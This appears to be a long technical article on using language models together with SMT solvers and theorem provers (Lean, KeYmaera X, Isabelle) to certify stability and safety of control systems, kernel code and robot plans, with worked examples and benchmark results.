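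Nonlinear systems have no comparable procedure. Even a system with polynomial equations may have no polynomial Lyapunov function. The *LLM2Cert* benchmark (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes one such system, a two-variable example that Liu and Fitzsimmons published this year. It returns to its resting point from every starting state, but no polynomial Lyapunov function can certify this.

Since the early 2000s, engineers have often used sum-of-squares programming, which relies on the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. For example, 3x² + 2xy + 2y² equals 2x² + y² + (x + y)². The user picks a template, such as all polynomials of degree four, and an optimisation program searches for coefficients that make both V and −V′ sums of squares. This problem is convex, so the program cannot get stuck in a local optimum. But the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables,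 and the program works with rounded numbers. Cao and colleagues tested SynNLF, a recent tool that learns polynomial Lyapunov functions and checks them this way. It certified seven of eight systems by its own standard, but only three of the seven certificates passed a strict recheck.

Counterexample-guided synthesis is a propose-check-refine loop that needs no language model. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate, 2020) describes one in which a learner fills in the coefficients of a template and the solver Z3 looks for a state where the resulting function fails. On the spring, the learner might start with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, which is the energy guess. The counterexample x = 1, y = 0 then adds the constraint that b must be positive, because V′ at that point is −b. If the learner now changes only b, to 1, it gets x² + xy + y², which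 also passes.

Each counterexample adds two linear inequalities, one for V and one for V′, and the learner must satisfy them all at once. Ahmed and colleagues tested the loop on random linear systems, starting from a deliberately bad guess. With ten variables, the loop took about 27 rounds and 45 seconds on average, and 7 runs in 100 exceeded the three-minute limit. On a nonlinear system with six variables, it found a certificate in 18 seconds, while SOSTOOLS, a standard sum-of-squares program, found none of degree two or four.

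One of Ahmed and colleagues' test cases is a family of systems with adjustable stiffness 2 + μ, which includes the spring. The loop found the certificate (μ + 2)x² + y². At μ = −1 this is x² + y², the guess that failed above. They could accept it because they required only V′ ≤ 0.

They also tried replacing the learner with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that works with rounded numbers. For the system x′ = −x − 1.5x²y³, y′ = −y³ + 0.5x³y², the function x² + 3y² is a valid certificate because the x³y³ terms in its time derivative cancel exactly. After 99 counterexamples, Gurobi had reached roughly 1.0007x² + 2.9993y², which leaves a small multiple of x³y³ in the derivative. This remainder hardly matters near the origin, so simulations there would not have revealed the problem. Farther out it outweighs the other terms, and the function increases along the trajectory through x = 50, y = −50.

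### How a solver decides nonlinear inequalities

Exact methods exist for polynomials. Z3 can handle a number such as √2 without rounding by storing the polynomial x² − 2 and two fractions that enclose only that root. These methods always reach an answer in principle, but the computation they need grows steeply with the number of variables. No method can decide every formula once sines are allowed.

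Interval methods work with ranges instead of single values. To check whether V′ = −2x² − 2y² can be zero or more, a solver might consider the box where x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1. There x² is between 1 and 4 and y² is between 0 and 1, so V′ is between −10 and −2, and the solver can discard the whole box. If the range for a box doesn't settle the question, the solver cuts the box in half and checks each half. This also works for sines and exponentials, as long as the solver can bound them on an interval.

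Cutting boxes could go on forever, so the solver needs a rule for stopping. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) introduced one that depends on a small positive number δ, chosen by the user. The solver answers either *unsat*, which means that the formula has no solution, or *δ-sat*, which means that it has a solution if every equation may be off by up to δ. For instance, x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ.

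Gao and colleagues proved that a procedure of this kind always finishes if every variable has a bounded range. The functions involved are continuous, so a bounded range has a grid fine enough that no function changes by more than a fraction of δ between neighbouring points, and a finite number of evaluations is enough to get an answer. That number may be very large, and the problem is NP-complete with exponentials and trigonometric functions. The solver dReal implements this idea. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), it can also write out proofs of its answers for a theorem prover to check. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extended the approach to formulas in which the certificate's coefficients are also unknown, so that one solver both guesses the coefficients and checks them.

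An *unsat* answer from such a solver is as reliable as one from any other solver. Gao and colleagues argue that *δ-sat* is also useful, because a system that a tiny disturbance could make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. This seems right for barriers, but *δ-sat* causes trouble for Lyapunov functions, because V′ is zero at the resting point by definition and nearly zero around it. With δ = 0.001, the solver returns *δ-sat* for the good certificate for the spring, because at x = 0.01 and y = 0, V′ is −0.0002, which is within 0.001 of zero. A smaller δ shrinks the region where this happens but does not eliminate it.

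The usual workaround is to exclude a small ball around the resting point from the check. One published example for FOSSIL 2.0, a tool that trains small neural networks as certificates, excludes a ball of radius 0.01. The proof then does not cover the system's behavior inside the ball, where the system is supposed to end up.

### A language model as the guesser

Someone still has to choose the template. Taheri and colleagues observe that experts have mostly passed on this skill in ordinary language, as advice about which kinds of function tend to work for which kinds of system. To test whether a language model had learned it, they used a benchmark of 100 systems with one to eight variables. Some of the systems change continuously and others change in steps, and 68 of the 100 also need a controller.

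For each system, the program first searches a database of solved problems for a similar one and shows it to the language model, with a warning not to copy it. The model then proposes a barrier with numerical coefficients. The program tests the barrier on 5,000 random states, which quickly eliminates most bad guesses, and sends those that pass to an SMT solver (Z3, Yices or cvc5). If the check fails, the model receives the violated conditions and the counterexamples. It can refine a proposal up to four times, first by changing only the coefficients and later by adding or removing terms. It can also start over up to four times, for at most 25 proposals in total.

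When a system needs a controller, the model has to propose the controller and the barrier together, since a barrier that works for one controller may fail for another. One such system has four variables and a pendulum-like term, −0.95 sin(x₁). The model proposed the barrier x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4 and a controller that cancels most of the sine term with 0.8 sin(x₁) and pushes every variable strongly towards zero.

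Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 of the 100 problems in this way, and GPT-4o solved 46. With a single prompt, they solved 41 and 17. Of Claude's 90 successes, 49 came on the first proposal. Taheri and colleagues credit the database for the improvement from 41 to 49, though a gap of eight problems may be partly luck. Most of the gain came from later attempts. It is hard to say how much the counterexamples contributed to it, because the single-prompt runs had one attempt and the full system had up to 25. A fairer comparison would have given the model 25 independent guesses.

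The database may also have helped more here than it would on more varied problems, since a solved example is more useful when the next problem is nearly the same. When Cao and colleagues assembled their own benchmark, they kept only 32 of these 100 systems. They discarded 13 as close variants of others and 54 because the dynamics were simpler than they looked or duplicated a simpler system.

The checks were not always exact either. Some of the solvers cannot handle a sine, so the program sometimes replaced it with a polynomial. A common choice is x − x³/6, which gives 0.67 at x = 2, where the sine is 0.91. A proof that uses the polynomial doesn't apply to the original system unless someone also bounds the error. In the pendulum-like example, the replacement makes no difference because the controller is strong enough that the barrier holds for any function no larger than |x₁|.

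Most of the ten unsolved problems combine trigonometric and exponential terms. The model never found a suitable barrier for some of them, and for others the solvers ran out of time checking a barrier that may have been correct.

### Handing the hard inequalities to Lean

A theorem prover can check a proof about the exact sine function, at the resting point itself, with no δ. Cao and colleagues therefore combined SMT solvers with Lean in a program called LLM2Cert. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposes both the certificates and the proofs. They first proved in Lean that the Lyapunov and barrier conditions imply stability and safety, so for each new system only a list of inequalities, which they call obligations, remains to be proved.

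The running example has two variables, a cosine in one equation and a controller whose outputs must stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed a simple controller and, with signs as above, the barrier B = x² + y² − 1. Four conditions then had to be proved: the controller respects its limits, B has the right sign on the starting set, B has the right sign on the unsafe set, and B falls everywhere on the circle x² + y² = 1. A quick test on random states found no violation. The solver cvc5 then proved the condition on the controller's limits, and Z3 proved both conditions on the sign of B.

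The obligation about the circle contains the cosine, which Z3 and Yices do not support. dReal does, but it needs bounded variables, and the problem statement allowed x and y to be any real numbers. The remaining solver, cvc5, reached its 30-second limit without an answer. The obligation then went to Lean, where the language model may write the proof but not change the statement. The model's first attempt cited a fact about cosines under an incomplete name, and its second used another lemma with the wrong syntax. The model received Lean's error message after each failure, and its third attempt passed.

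The accepted proof bounds the rate at which B falls on the circle. The controller contributes at least 1 to this rate, and the cross terms subtract at most 0.7. The remaining term is a multiple of 1 + cos x, which is never negative because cos x is at least −1, the only property of the cosine that the proof uses. So B falls at a rate of at least 0.3.

This example slightly overstates Lean's advantage. A person would notice that x and y lie between −1 and 1 on the circle, and could have given dReal those bounds. Given enough time, a δ-complete solver would then have had to return *unsat*, because the margin is 0.3 and δ is only 0.001.

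### What each checker contributes

Cao and colleagues tested the program on 105 systems: 80 from earlier papers, 11 they extended and 14 they constructed. Each system comes with exact conditions and no excluded ball. The program was allowed five proposals and 40 minutes per system. It certified 81 systems, 63 of them without feedback on the certificate. It also certified eight of the ten systems that Taheri and colleagues had failed to certify, but it used a much newer language model as well as Lean, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

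They also ran it with each kind of checker alone. To compare the checkers on identical questions, they then took the 81 certificates that the full program had verified and tried to prove them again:

| Checker | Systems certified from scratch (of 105) | Fixed certificates, polynomial systems (of 41) | Fixed certificates, other systems (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers alone | 57 | 41 | 18 |
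| Lean alone | 60 | 30 | 34 |
| Both | 81 | 41 | 40 |

The solvers left 22 of the 81 fixed certificates unresolved, all for systems with terms such as sines or exponentials. Raising the time limit per obligation from 30 seconds to 15 minutes only increased the number they verified from 58 to 59. Lean alone proved 21 of the 22, but it failed on 16 certificates that the solvers had verified. It took almost ten minutes per successful certificate, compared with under four seconds for the solvers. An SMT solver can work through a polynomial inequality that would take a long, tedious formal proof, while a prover can use a single fact about the cosine to settle a case the solver can't.

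Both failed on one certificate, which required a proof of radial unboundedness, a property for which the program has no solver formula. The language model found a Lean proof in the original run, but not when Cao and colleagues repeated the attempt.

The comparison on fixed certificates is biased toward the combination, because it uses only the 81 certificates on which the combination had already succeeded. A solver working alone might have done better with certificates chosen to suit it. The runs from scratch are better evidence, since each checker could receive another certificate after rejecting one. In those runs, the combination certified 81 systems, while the checkers alone certified 57 and 60. The advantage was largest on the 14 constructed systems, where the combination certified eight and each checker alone certified only one.

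The choice of where to send each obligation has a limited effect. Polynomial obligations go to the solvers by a fixed rule, and the language model chooses where to send many of the others. It sent 19 obligations directly to Lean, but the solvers could have proved 17 of them in 30 seconds. Trying the solvers first would have verified 80 of the 81 certificates in less time.

Detailed feedback helps a language model repair many more failed proofs. Cao and colleagues had the model retry 26 obligations whose first Lean proof had failed. It repaired one when given only the fact that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw error output, and 21 when given sorted errors, the remaining goal and suggested lemmas.

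The results called "verified" were also checked in different ways. Solvers settled 253 of the 296 obligations, and LLM2Cert accepts their *unsat* answers without a proof. Lean's kernel checked only the other 43. Most of the certificates, including every one for a polynomial system, therefore depend on large solver programs being free of bugs.

### How close are these systems to real machines?

Both benchmarks are far from representing an industrial plant, and BarrierBench is the less realistic of the two. One of its examples moves in discrete steps, each bringing the state a hundred times closer to the origin, so almost any bowl-shaped function certifies it. The pendulum-like system has one control input for each of its four variables, with no limit on the size of the inputs. One of those inputs changes the position directly, while a real motor can only apply a force, which changes the velocity.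 Cao and colleagues excluded all nine BarrierBench systems with five or more variables from their selection. In some, the controller cancelled the nonlinear terms, and in others the additional variables were simple linear chains or had no real influence.

Some systems in their own benchmark have limits on the controls, and 25 of the 105 have five or more variables. But 14 of those 25 are equations that they constructed for the purpose, and no system in the benchmark has more than about ten variables. One system is a drone that can move only in a vertical plane, with two rotors and six variables instead of the usual twelve. Most of the equations are also deterministic, with no wind gusts or sensor noise, and they may not match any particular machine.

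LLM2Cert might certify some of the 24 systems it failed on if it had more time, but it is unclear how many. At least 18 of those attempts ended with a timeout or an exhausted time budget, and one ended because the company hosting the language model limited the number of requests.

A more basic gap is that Cao and colleagues leave hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with discrete jumps, to future work. Every system in their benchmark changes either continuously or in discrete steps, but the landing drone does both. A proof about such a system has to cover the program and the physics together, and some theorem provers have a special logic for this.

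## How does a theorem prover check a language model's proof about a controller?

The special logic for this is differential dynamic logic, in which one formula describes both the controller and the physical system it controls. André Platzer developed the logic, and its best-known theorem prover is KeYmaera X.

### The landing drone as one formula

In slightly simplified notation, this formula states that the drone's controller from the first section is safe:

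```
(b > 0 and v² ≤ 2bh)  →
  [ repeat:
      either (test v² ≤ 2b(h − vT); a := 0)  or  a := b;
      t := 0;
      h′ = −v, v′ = −a, t′ = 1   while t ≤ T and v ≥ 0
  ] (h = 0 → v = 0)
```

The first line holds the starting assumptions. The square brackets contain a program. The controller either coasts (a = 0) or brakes (a = b), but it may coast only if the test passes. Then the clock restarts and the drone moves for any length of time up to T. The program repeats these steps any number of times.

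The square brackets mean "after every possible run of this program". The formula therefore means that the drone's speed is zero whenever its height is zero, however many times the loop repeats and however long each motion lasts. Because a run may end at any moment, this condition applies throughout the descent, not only at the end.

To prove it in KeYmaera X, the user gives the loop rule an invariant, here b > 0 and v² ≤ 2bh. The rule leaves three goals: the assumptions imply the invariant, one pass through the loop preserves it, and the invariant implies the final claim. The first and third are easy. The second splits into a coasting case and a braking case.

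For braking, the user can apply the differential invariant rule, which turns a claim about all future time into a claim about rates of change. The user then only needs to show that 2bh − v² never decreases. The rule substitutes −v for h′ and −b for v′ in its derivative, which leaves −2bv + 2bv ≥ 0. This goal contains no derivatives, so Z3 can decide it using algebra. The usual SMT theories cannot state the calculus theorem that justifies this reduction, but the prover includes it as a rule.

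KeYmaera X has a small kernel, as Lean does, but it accepts Z3's answers about arithmetic without a proof that the kernel could check. Anyone who relies on a theorem proved with those answers is therefore also relying on Z3.

Differential game logic adds a second player. Suppose the engineers do not yet have a rule for when to coast and want to know only whether a safe controller exists. One player, Angel, represents the controller and chooses between coasting and braking. The other, Demon, represents everything outside the controller's power and chooses how long each motion lasts and how many rounds there are. A formula with angle brackets instead of square ones means that Angel has a strategy that makes the final condition true whatever Demon does. This is easy to prove for the drone because Angel can brake every time, but the drone then stops in mid-air and never lands.

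### GPT-5 writes the proof script

Proofs in KeYmaera X are usually scripts of tactics. The prover has heuristics that pick a rule from the shape of the formula, but harder theorems need an expert. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, including Platzer, replaced the expert with OpenAI's GPT-5 (2026). They believe nobody had tried this before for hybrid systems in a logic like KeYmaera X's. Language models have had little to learn from because few KeYmaera X proofs are online.

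GPT-5 first analyses the formula to identify which player controls what and in which regions the system behaves differently. Then, in a loop, GPT-5 proposes a script and KeYmaera X runs it. If the proof is incomplete, GPT-5 summarises its state, and the next prompt contains this summary instead of the full record. The summary must include the overall plan, the last script word for word, the goals still open, the mistakes so far and their remedies, and any approach that a counterexample has ruled out.

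Every request for a script also includes a long guide to the tactic language, with advice to add only one or two steps at a time and to insert print commands, so that the prover's output shows what is left to prove.

A recorded attempt to prove a chemical reactor safe shows how such a script can fail. Two substances, A and B, react and heat the reactor, and the temperature must never exceed a limit Tmax. If r is the speed of the reaction, the amount of A falls at the rate k₁r and the temperature rises at the rate k₂r. So k₁·Temp + k₂·A is constant, because its rate of change is k₁k₂r − k₂k₁r = 0. If this sum starts at k₁·Tmax or less, the temperature can never exceed Tmax, since the amount of A cannot be negative.

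GPT-5 built its invariant on this sum and the matching one for B, which was the right idea, but KeYmaera X rejected the script. Four commands in a row told the prover to split the first assumption on its list into two parts. After the first split, the prover moved the parts to the end of the list, so the second command applied to an assumption that could not be split. The main goal, that the reaction preserves the invariant, was also still unproved. Trying to split the wrong assumption is an easy error to fix once the prover has reported it, and many of the rounds presumably go to repairs of this kind.

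### Five cases

Kabra and colleagues tried the program on five problems, running each in two batches of four parallel attempts. A batch ended when one attempt found a proof or when the four together had cost $12 in GPT-5 calls, so each problem was limited to eight attempts and $24.

| Problem | What the proof must establish | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | Adding animals can keep both populations above a minimum | $12.0, no proof | $3.6, 28 min |
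| Train | The train can stop before the end of its permitted track, using ordinary brakes and slow-acting air brakes | $7.0, 44 min | $5.2, 31 min |
| Chemical reactor | The temperature stays below a limit, however someone switches the reaction on and off | $2.0, 17 min | $3.7, 32 min |
| Nuclear plant coolant | The system absorbs enough heat by a deadline without using too much coolant | $6.9, 47 min | $5.8, 40 min |
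| Coupled oscillators | Some starting position keeps the sum of two swings below a limit forever | $3.3, 27 min | $5.5, 41 min |

The program proved all five theorems, and nine of the ten batches produced a proof. KeYmaera X's existing automation proved none of the theorems. An expert had needed three days to prove the coolant theorem by hand, although Kabra and colleagues call this figure anecdotal.

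They also ran a version that gave GPT-5 the full list of earlier scripts and their outcomes instead of a summary. This version proved only two of the five problems, the reactor and the oscillators. One misplaced command can produce pages of prover output, so condensing it plausibly helps. The evidence is the three problems that only the version with summaries solved. If summaries made no difference and chance decided each of those three, all of them would still favour summaries one time in eight. For the reactor, the version without summaries cost slightly less, at 5.1 dollars for both batches instead of 5.7.

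### The proof about predators and prey

Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators. The Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of the two populations, are

x′ = ax − bxy,  y′ = dxy − gy

Here a, b, d and g are positive constants (b is no longer the braking rate). Prey breed and are eaten by predators, which multiply when they have prey to eat and otherwise die off. A forest department must keep at least x_min prey and y_min predators. It can only add animals, and only when funding arrives, at unpredictable intervals. Angel chooses how many animals to add. Demon chooses how many intervals there are and how long each one lasts.

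Left alone, the two populations usually rise and fall in cycles and may drop below their minimums. But they stay constant if x = g/d and y = a/b, because births and deaths then balance. For example, if a = 0.4, b = 0.02, d = 0.005 and g = 0.5, the equilibrium is 100 prey and 20 predators, where x′ = 40 − 40 = 0 and y′ = 10 − 10 = 0. If the forest has 70 prey and 12 predators, the department adds 30 prey and 8 predators and never needs to add more. This works as long as the equilibrium lies above both minimums, which the theorem assumes.

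GPT-5's script turns this idea into a proof in 49 lines. It starts with a loop invariant:

x_min ≤ x ≤ g/d,  y_min ≤ y ≤ a/b

along with facts about the constants, such as a > 0. The upper limits are there because the department cannot remove animals, so it can reach the equilibrium only from below.

Next, the script has to show that a suitable number of animals exists, which it does by specifying g/d − x prey and a/b − y predators. Both numbers must be nonnegative, which Z3 derives from the upper limits in the invariant.

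The script must next show that populations at the equilibrium of the differential equation stay there. The differential invariant rule from the drone proof doesn't apply directly. To prove that x stays at g/d, that rule requires x′ to be zero without assuming that the system is at the equilibrium, and elsewhere x′ is usually not zero. GPT-5 instead used the less common differential radical invariant rule. Under this rule, a quantity such as dx − g stays at zero if it and all its time derivatives are zero at the start. For polynomial equations, checking finitely many derivatives is enough, because from some point on each is a combination of the quantity and its earlier derivatives. Here x′ = x(a − by) is zero when y = a/b, and y′ = y(dx − g) is zero when x = g/d.

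The remaining steps are arithmetic. Z3 confirms that if x = g/d throughout the interval and g/d ≥ x_min, then x ≥ x_min, and it confirms the corresponding statement for the predators.

| Step | Who or what did it | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for the equilibrium | GPT-5 | Insight into how the populations behave |
| Choose the invariant and name the numbers of animals | GPT-5 | Mostly follows from aiming for the equilibrium |
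| Choose the rule for the differential equation | GPT-5 | Specialist knowledge of the logic |
| Split the formula and apply the rules | KeYmaera X, following the script | Mechanical, but errors in the script are common |
| Prove the remaining inequalities and equations | Z3 | Mechanical |

The guide in the prompt does not explain the rarer rule, so GPT-5 presumably knew it from its training data. The guide did supply a different trick, which the script uses at four points. It introduces the fact that 1 = 1 to work around a bug that makes KeYmaera X reject a valid step. A bug that rejects valid steps adds work but cannot make the prover accept a false theorem.

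The theorem holds for all positive values of the four constants, for intervals of any length and for any number of rounds. Numerical tools for such equations usually cover a fixed period. In a 2025 competition for these tools, the Lotka–Volterra task covered 3.64 units of time. However, the strategy assumes that the department can count the animals exactly and, if necessary, release a non-integer number of wolves.

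### How hard were the five problems?

The first of the loop rule's three goals is to prove that the loop invariant follows from the starting assumptions. The forest theorem's assumptions must therefore have implied x ≤ g/d and y ≤ a/b, which is a strong hint to aim for those values. The reactor theorem assumes the bounds on the conserved sums, and the coolant theorem's assumptions include a long formula that describes when safe control is still possible. GPT-5 had to recognise what these assumptions were for but did not have to invent them.

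Two of the problems also have simple solutions. Angel can place both oscillators at rest at the origin, where every rate of change is zero, so their sum stays at zero forever. Kabra and colleagues describe the choice of starting position as delicate because the motion is chaotic. The train can brake all the time. Its starting assumption is the drone's stopping condition with different variable names, and the air brakes and rolling resistance only slow the train further. Even this solution is laborious to prove formally, because the prover has to follow the switches between the air brake's modes.

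Kabra and colleagues designed the five problems to be hard and report that existing automatic tools can solve none of them, so the zero score for KeYmaera X's automation largely reflects the choice of problems. The automation proves many easier theorems. Five successes out of five are also compatible with a much lower success rate, since a program that solves 55% of such problems would solve all five about one time in twenty. Kabra and colleagues set the 12-dollar limit after observing that the reasoning tended to diverge beyond it, and they do not report using a separate set of problems for the final test.

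This makes it hard to predict what would happen on a sixth problem, especially one whose assumptions nobody has worked out yet. It doesn't cast doubt on the five proofs, which anyone can rerun.

### From a theorem to a controller

A proof that Angel can win does not give engineers a usable controller, as the hovering drone shows. They would rather have a control envelope, a set of conditions that state when each choice is safe. Any controller that stays within the envelope is safe. The drone's controller already has an envelope, which lets it coast when the test passes and brake at any time. Engineers can choose a fast or gentle controller within the envelope, or use the envelope to supervise a controller they don't trust.

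Kabra and colleagues also used GPT-5 to find envelopes. They removed some of the starting assumptions from the five problems, so the program had to find both a strategy and the conditions under which it succeeds. The program works backwards through the game and attaches to each part a condition that must be true when play enters that part for Angel to still be able to win.

Some of these conditions can be computed directly. For example, if x must be at least 5 after the assignment x := z + 2, then z must be at least 3 before it. For loops, continuous motion and free choices, computing the condition is often impractical, so GPT-5 guesses it. In the forest example, it might guess that the populations must be at the equilibrium before an interval starts. Z3 checks the guess if it can, and otherwise KeYmaera X's built-in automation does.

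If the check fails, GPT-5 chooses between two responses. If the guess seems right but hard to prove, GPT-5 can call the whole proof-writing program described above. If a guess seems wrong, either here or in a part the program has already processed, GPT-5 goes back to that part and guesses again.

For the forest, the program found that the department must choose additions that make x = g/d and y = a/b. It also found the missing assumptions that neither population may start above its equilibrium value and that the equilibrium must lie above both minimums. This is better evidence of insight than the verification result, but GPT-5 again had help, because each problem came with an English description of the desired solution. For the forest, the solution was to set the system to its equilibrium as soon as possible, and for the oscillators, it was to keep the two in antiphase.

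The program found correct envelopes for four of the five problems, with four parallel attempts and a budget of ten dollars per problem. Kabra and colleagues do not say which problem it failed on, but only the coolant system used the full budget. The reactor and the oscillators cost 0.7 dollars each, less than any verification batch for the same problems, perhaps because the program breaks each problem into small claims that existing automation can often handle. An earlier tool for finding envelopes solved none of the five, though it might have succeeded with hand-written heuristics for each case.

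Kabra and colleagues then removed both responses to a failed check and used a fixed procedure instead, which retried each failed guess twice and then went back to an earlier one. This version solved two problems, the reactor and the oscillators, the same two that GPT-5 had proved without summaries. In both experiments, then, these two problems were the easy ones, and the additional machinery mattered for the harder ones.

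Another version of the program omitted the initial analysis and strategy planning. It produced verified envelopes for three problems, but one of them did not meet the requirements in the English description. Z3 and KeYmaera X could not reject it, because they check only the formulas.

### Proofs about an operating-system kernel

Much of the software in a machine, such as its operating-system kernel, contains no differential equations. seL4 is a small kernel, which keeps the other programs on a computer separate from one another. On a drone, such a kernel could stop a faulty camera program from overwriting the flight controller's memory. seL4's developers used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that its 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years and roughly 200,000 lines of proof script, and the project has maintained and extended it since.

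Isabelle gives language models far more to learn from than KeYmaera X does, and gives researchers far more theorems to test them on. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model with 7 billion parameters to write seL4 proofs. The training data contained about 200,000 proof steps, each with a machine-written explanation of its purpose. The resulting model, AutoReal-Prover, writes a whole proof in one pass without feedback from Isabelle, which then accepts or rejects it.

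The evaluation used one theory file from each of the ten categories of seL4 proofs. The seL4 project lists nine of these files as important, and the tenth is a substitute because the files listed for its category contained no theorems. With up to 256 attempts per theorem, the model proved 341 of the 660 theorems in these files (52%), all of which had been kept out of its training data. It proved 72% of the 123 theorems about one of the kernel's programming interfaces, but only 28% of the 46 theorems that connect the C code to the specification.

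The model proved 37% of the theorems within five attempts, 46% within 64, and 50% within 128. If every theorem had the same chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent, a model that proved 37% within five attempts would prove more than 99% within 64. Instead, this model proved many theorems within a few attempts and almost never proved the rest.

The successful proofs were also short, averaging about two steps each (670 steps for 341 theorems). The model's prompt included the definitions and lemmas that people had used to prove the same theorem. On a subset of 105 theorems, AutoReal-Prover proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. Finding the right lemmas is a large part of the work in a project of this size, so its success rate would probably be lower on theorems that nobody had proved yet.

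AutoReal-Prover also writes an explanation for each proof step. Its developers read all 670 explanations and found 94 that were wrong or irrelevant, 84 of them attached to the command that merely closes a finished proof. Isabelle had accepted all 341 proofs because it does not check the explanations, but these errors matter to an engineer who relies on the explanations to understand a proof.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead consults Isabelle after every step. A fine-tuned model, also with 7 billion parameters, suggests 128 possible next steps, and Isabelle tries them all. Some fail because the model gave the wrong name for a lemma or paired it with the wrong tactic, so a simple program substitutes similar names and common tactics and tries again. Two other tools look for counterexamples to the remaining goals,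 since a goal with a counterexample can't be proved. For one theorem about adding machine numbers, the model suggested 8,445 steps. Of these, 44% led to duplicates of earlier states, and 52% of the rest led to goals with a counterexample, so the search could ignore almost three quarters of the suggestions.

If the search fails, the program passes the 16 most promising unfinished proofs to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls SMT solvers and similar provers. The whole system proved 2,167 theorems, or 77.6% of those it tried, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. The system still proved about 70% of the theorems from parts of seL4 that were absent from the training data.

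The two studies used different theorems and different kinds of help, so their results of 77.6% and 52% are not directly comparable. Both studies suggest that short proofs are much easier. The system that consulted Isabelle proved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines, and the theorems it proved account for only 36% of the lines of human proof in the test.

He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save experts 71% of the effort of writing proofs. They gave it the first lines of each human proof and measured how early it could take over. The estimate is probably too high, because those lines came from finished proofs and so were always a correct start. An expert writing a new proof may spend days on an opening that doesn't work. In both studies, people had also written the theorem statements and the library of earlier lemmas, which is a considerable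 part of the work.

### Loop invariants for ordinary programs

Many smaller control programs never get a hand-written proof of this kind. Engineers can check them with a bounded model checker, which automatically searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps. To cover runs of any length, they again need a loop invariant, which a language model can suggest.

Suppose a counter starts at 3 and grows by 7 on every pass through a loop, and the program must never let it equal 700. Induction doesn't prove this directly, because a counter at 693 satisfies the claim but reaches 700 one pass later. The counter can never reach 693, but the induction step assumes only that the current value isn't 700. A method called k-induction assumes the claim holds for several passes in a row before checking the next one, but it fails in the same way, starting from 686, 679 and so on.

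A useful invariant is that the counter leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. This is true at the start, and adding 7 preserves it as long as the counter doesn't overflow. Since 700 leaves a remainder of 0, the counter can never equal 700. Like the forest proof, this proof takes one idea and some routine algebra.

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on the model checker of that name, describes a procedure that automates the search for loop invariants in C programs. The language model receives the body of the loop, the surrounding code and the property to prove, and it suggests several invariants. The checker tests each one with an SMT solver. It adds the valid ones to the assumptions for k-induction and returns the others to the language model for another try.

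A valid invariant may still be useless. For example, it is true that the counter is always at least 3, and the loop preserves this, but it does not rule out a value of 700. *Quokka* (2025) therefore checks both whether each suggested invariant is valid and whether it helps prove the property. It does not repair failed suggestions. The paper measures how much faster the verifier finishes with the language model than without it. This is a demanding standard because the verifier can solve many programs unaided.

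The same method should suit programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run much of the equipment in factories and power plants. A PLC repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its valves and motors, so its whole program is the body of one endless loop. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) lists several existing formal checkers for PLC code, including PLCverif, which CERN developed and has used in production since 2019, and a version of ESBMC that applies k-induction to PLC programs. For code written by language models, *PLCWorld* (2026) offers a benchmark based on simulated plants, which can expose a faulty program but cannot prove that a program is safe.

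## How are a language model's plans and actions checked in a working machine?

The controllers and programs in the last section stay the same while the machine runs, so one proof can cover everything they will do. A language model that directs a robot may write a different plan every time, and nobody knows how to prove that all its plans will be good. Engineers can instead check each plan before the robot starts, override individual actions while it moves, and investigate any decision that caused harm.

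### A rule about time

"Do not descend until the camera has confirmed that the landing site is clear" is a typical rule for a drone's plan. It concerns the order of events, which engineers often express in linear temporal logic (LTL). This logic starts from plain statements that are true or false at each moment and adds operators for time:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next moment |
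| G p | p is true now and at every later moment |
| F p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| p U q | q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that |

Let *low* mean that the drone is below 30 metres, and let *clear* mean that the camera has confirmed the site. The rule is then

(not low) U clear

A program can turn such a formula into an automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads a plan one moment at a time. Three states are enough here: waiting, satisfied and violated. The automaton starts in waiting. When *clear* becomes true, it moves to satisfied, but if *low* becomes true first, it moves to violated. It then stays in whichever of these two states it reached.

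Suppose the drone is hovering at 60 metres, and a language model proposes to photograph the site, descend to 20 metres and land. Assuming the photograph will show a clear site, the automaton moves from "waiting" to "satisfied" at the first step, and the plan passes. If the model had put the descent before the photograph, the automaton would have moved to "violated".

A plan that ends with the automaton still waiting also fails, because p U q requires q to become true eventually. A drone that never looks at the site and flies home at 60 metres therefore breaks the rule. The engineers probably did not intend to forbid this flight, and they could allow it by adding "or G (not low)".

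Checking a plan is much easier than the checks in the previous sections. A Lyapunov function has to meet its conditions at infinitely many states, whereas a plan is one finite list of actions from one known starting state. If every action has a predictable effect, the checker only has to follow the list to its end.

### SafePilot

*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) presents a planner built around checks of this kind. The user describes the task in a fixed format and writes the rules in English. A language model translates the rules into formulas, and a human expert reviews them. If the expert rejects a formula, the model tries again. Each set of rules goes through this process only once, and the resulting formulas are used for every plan.

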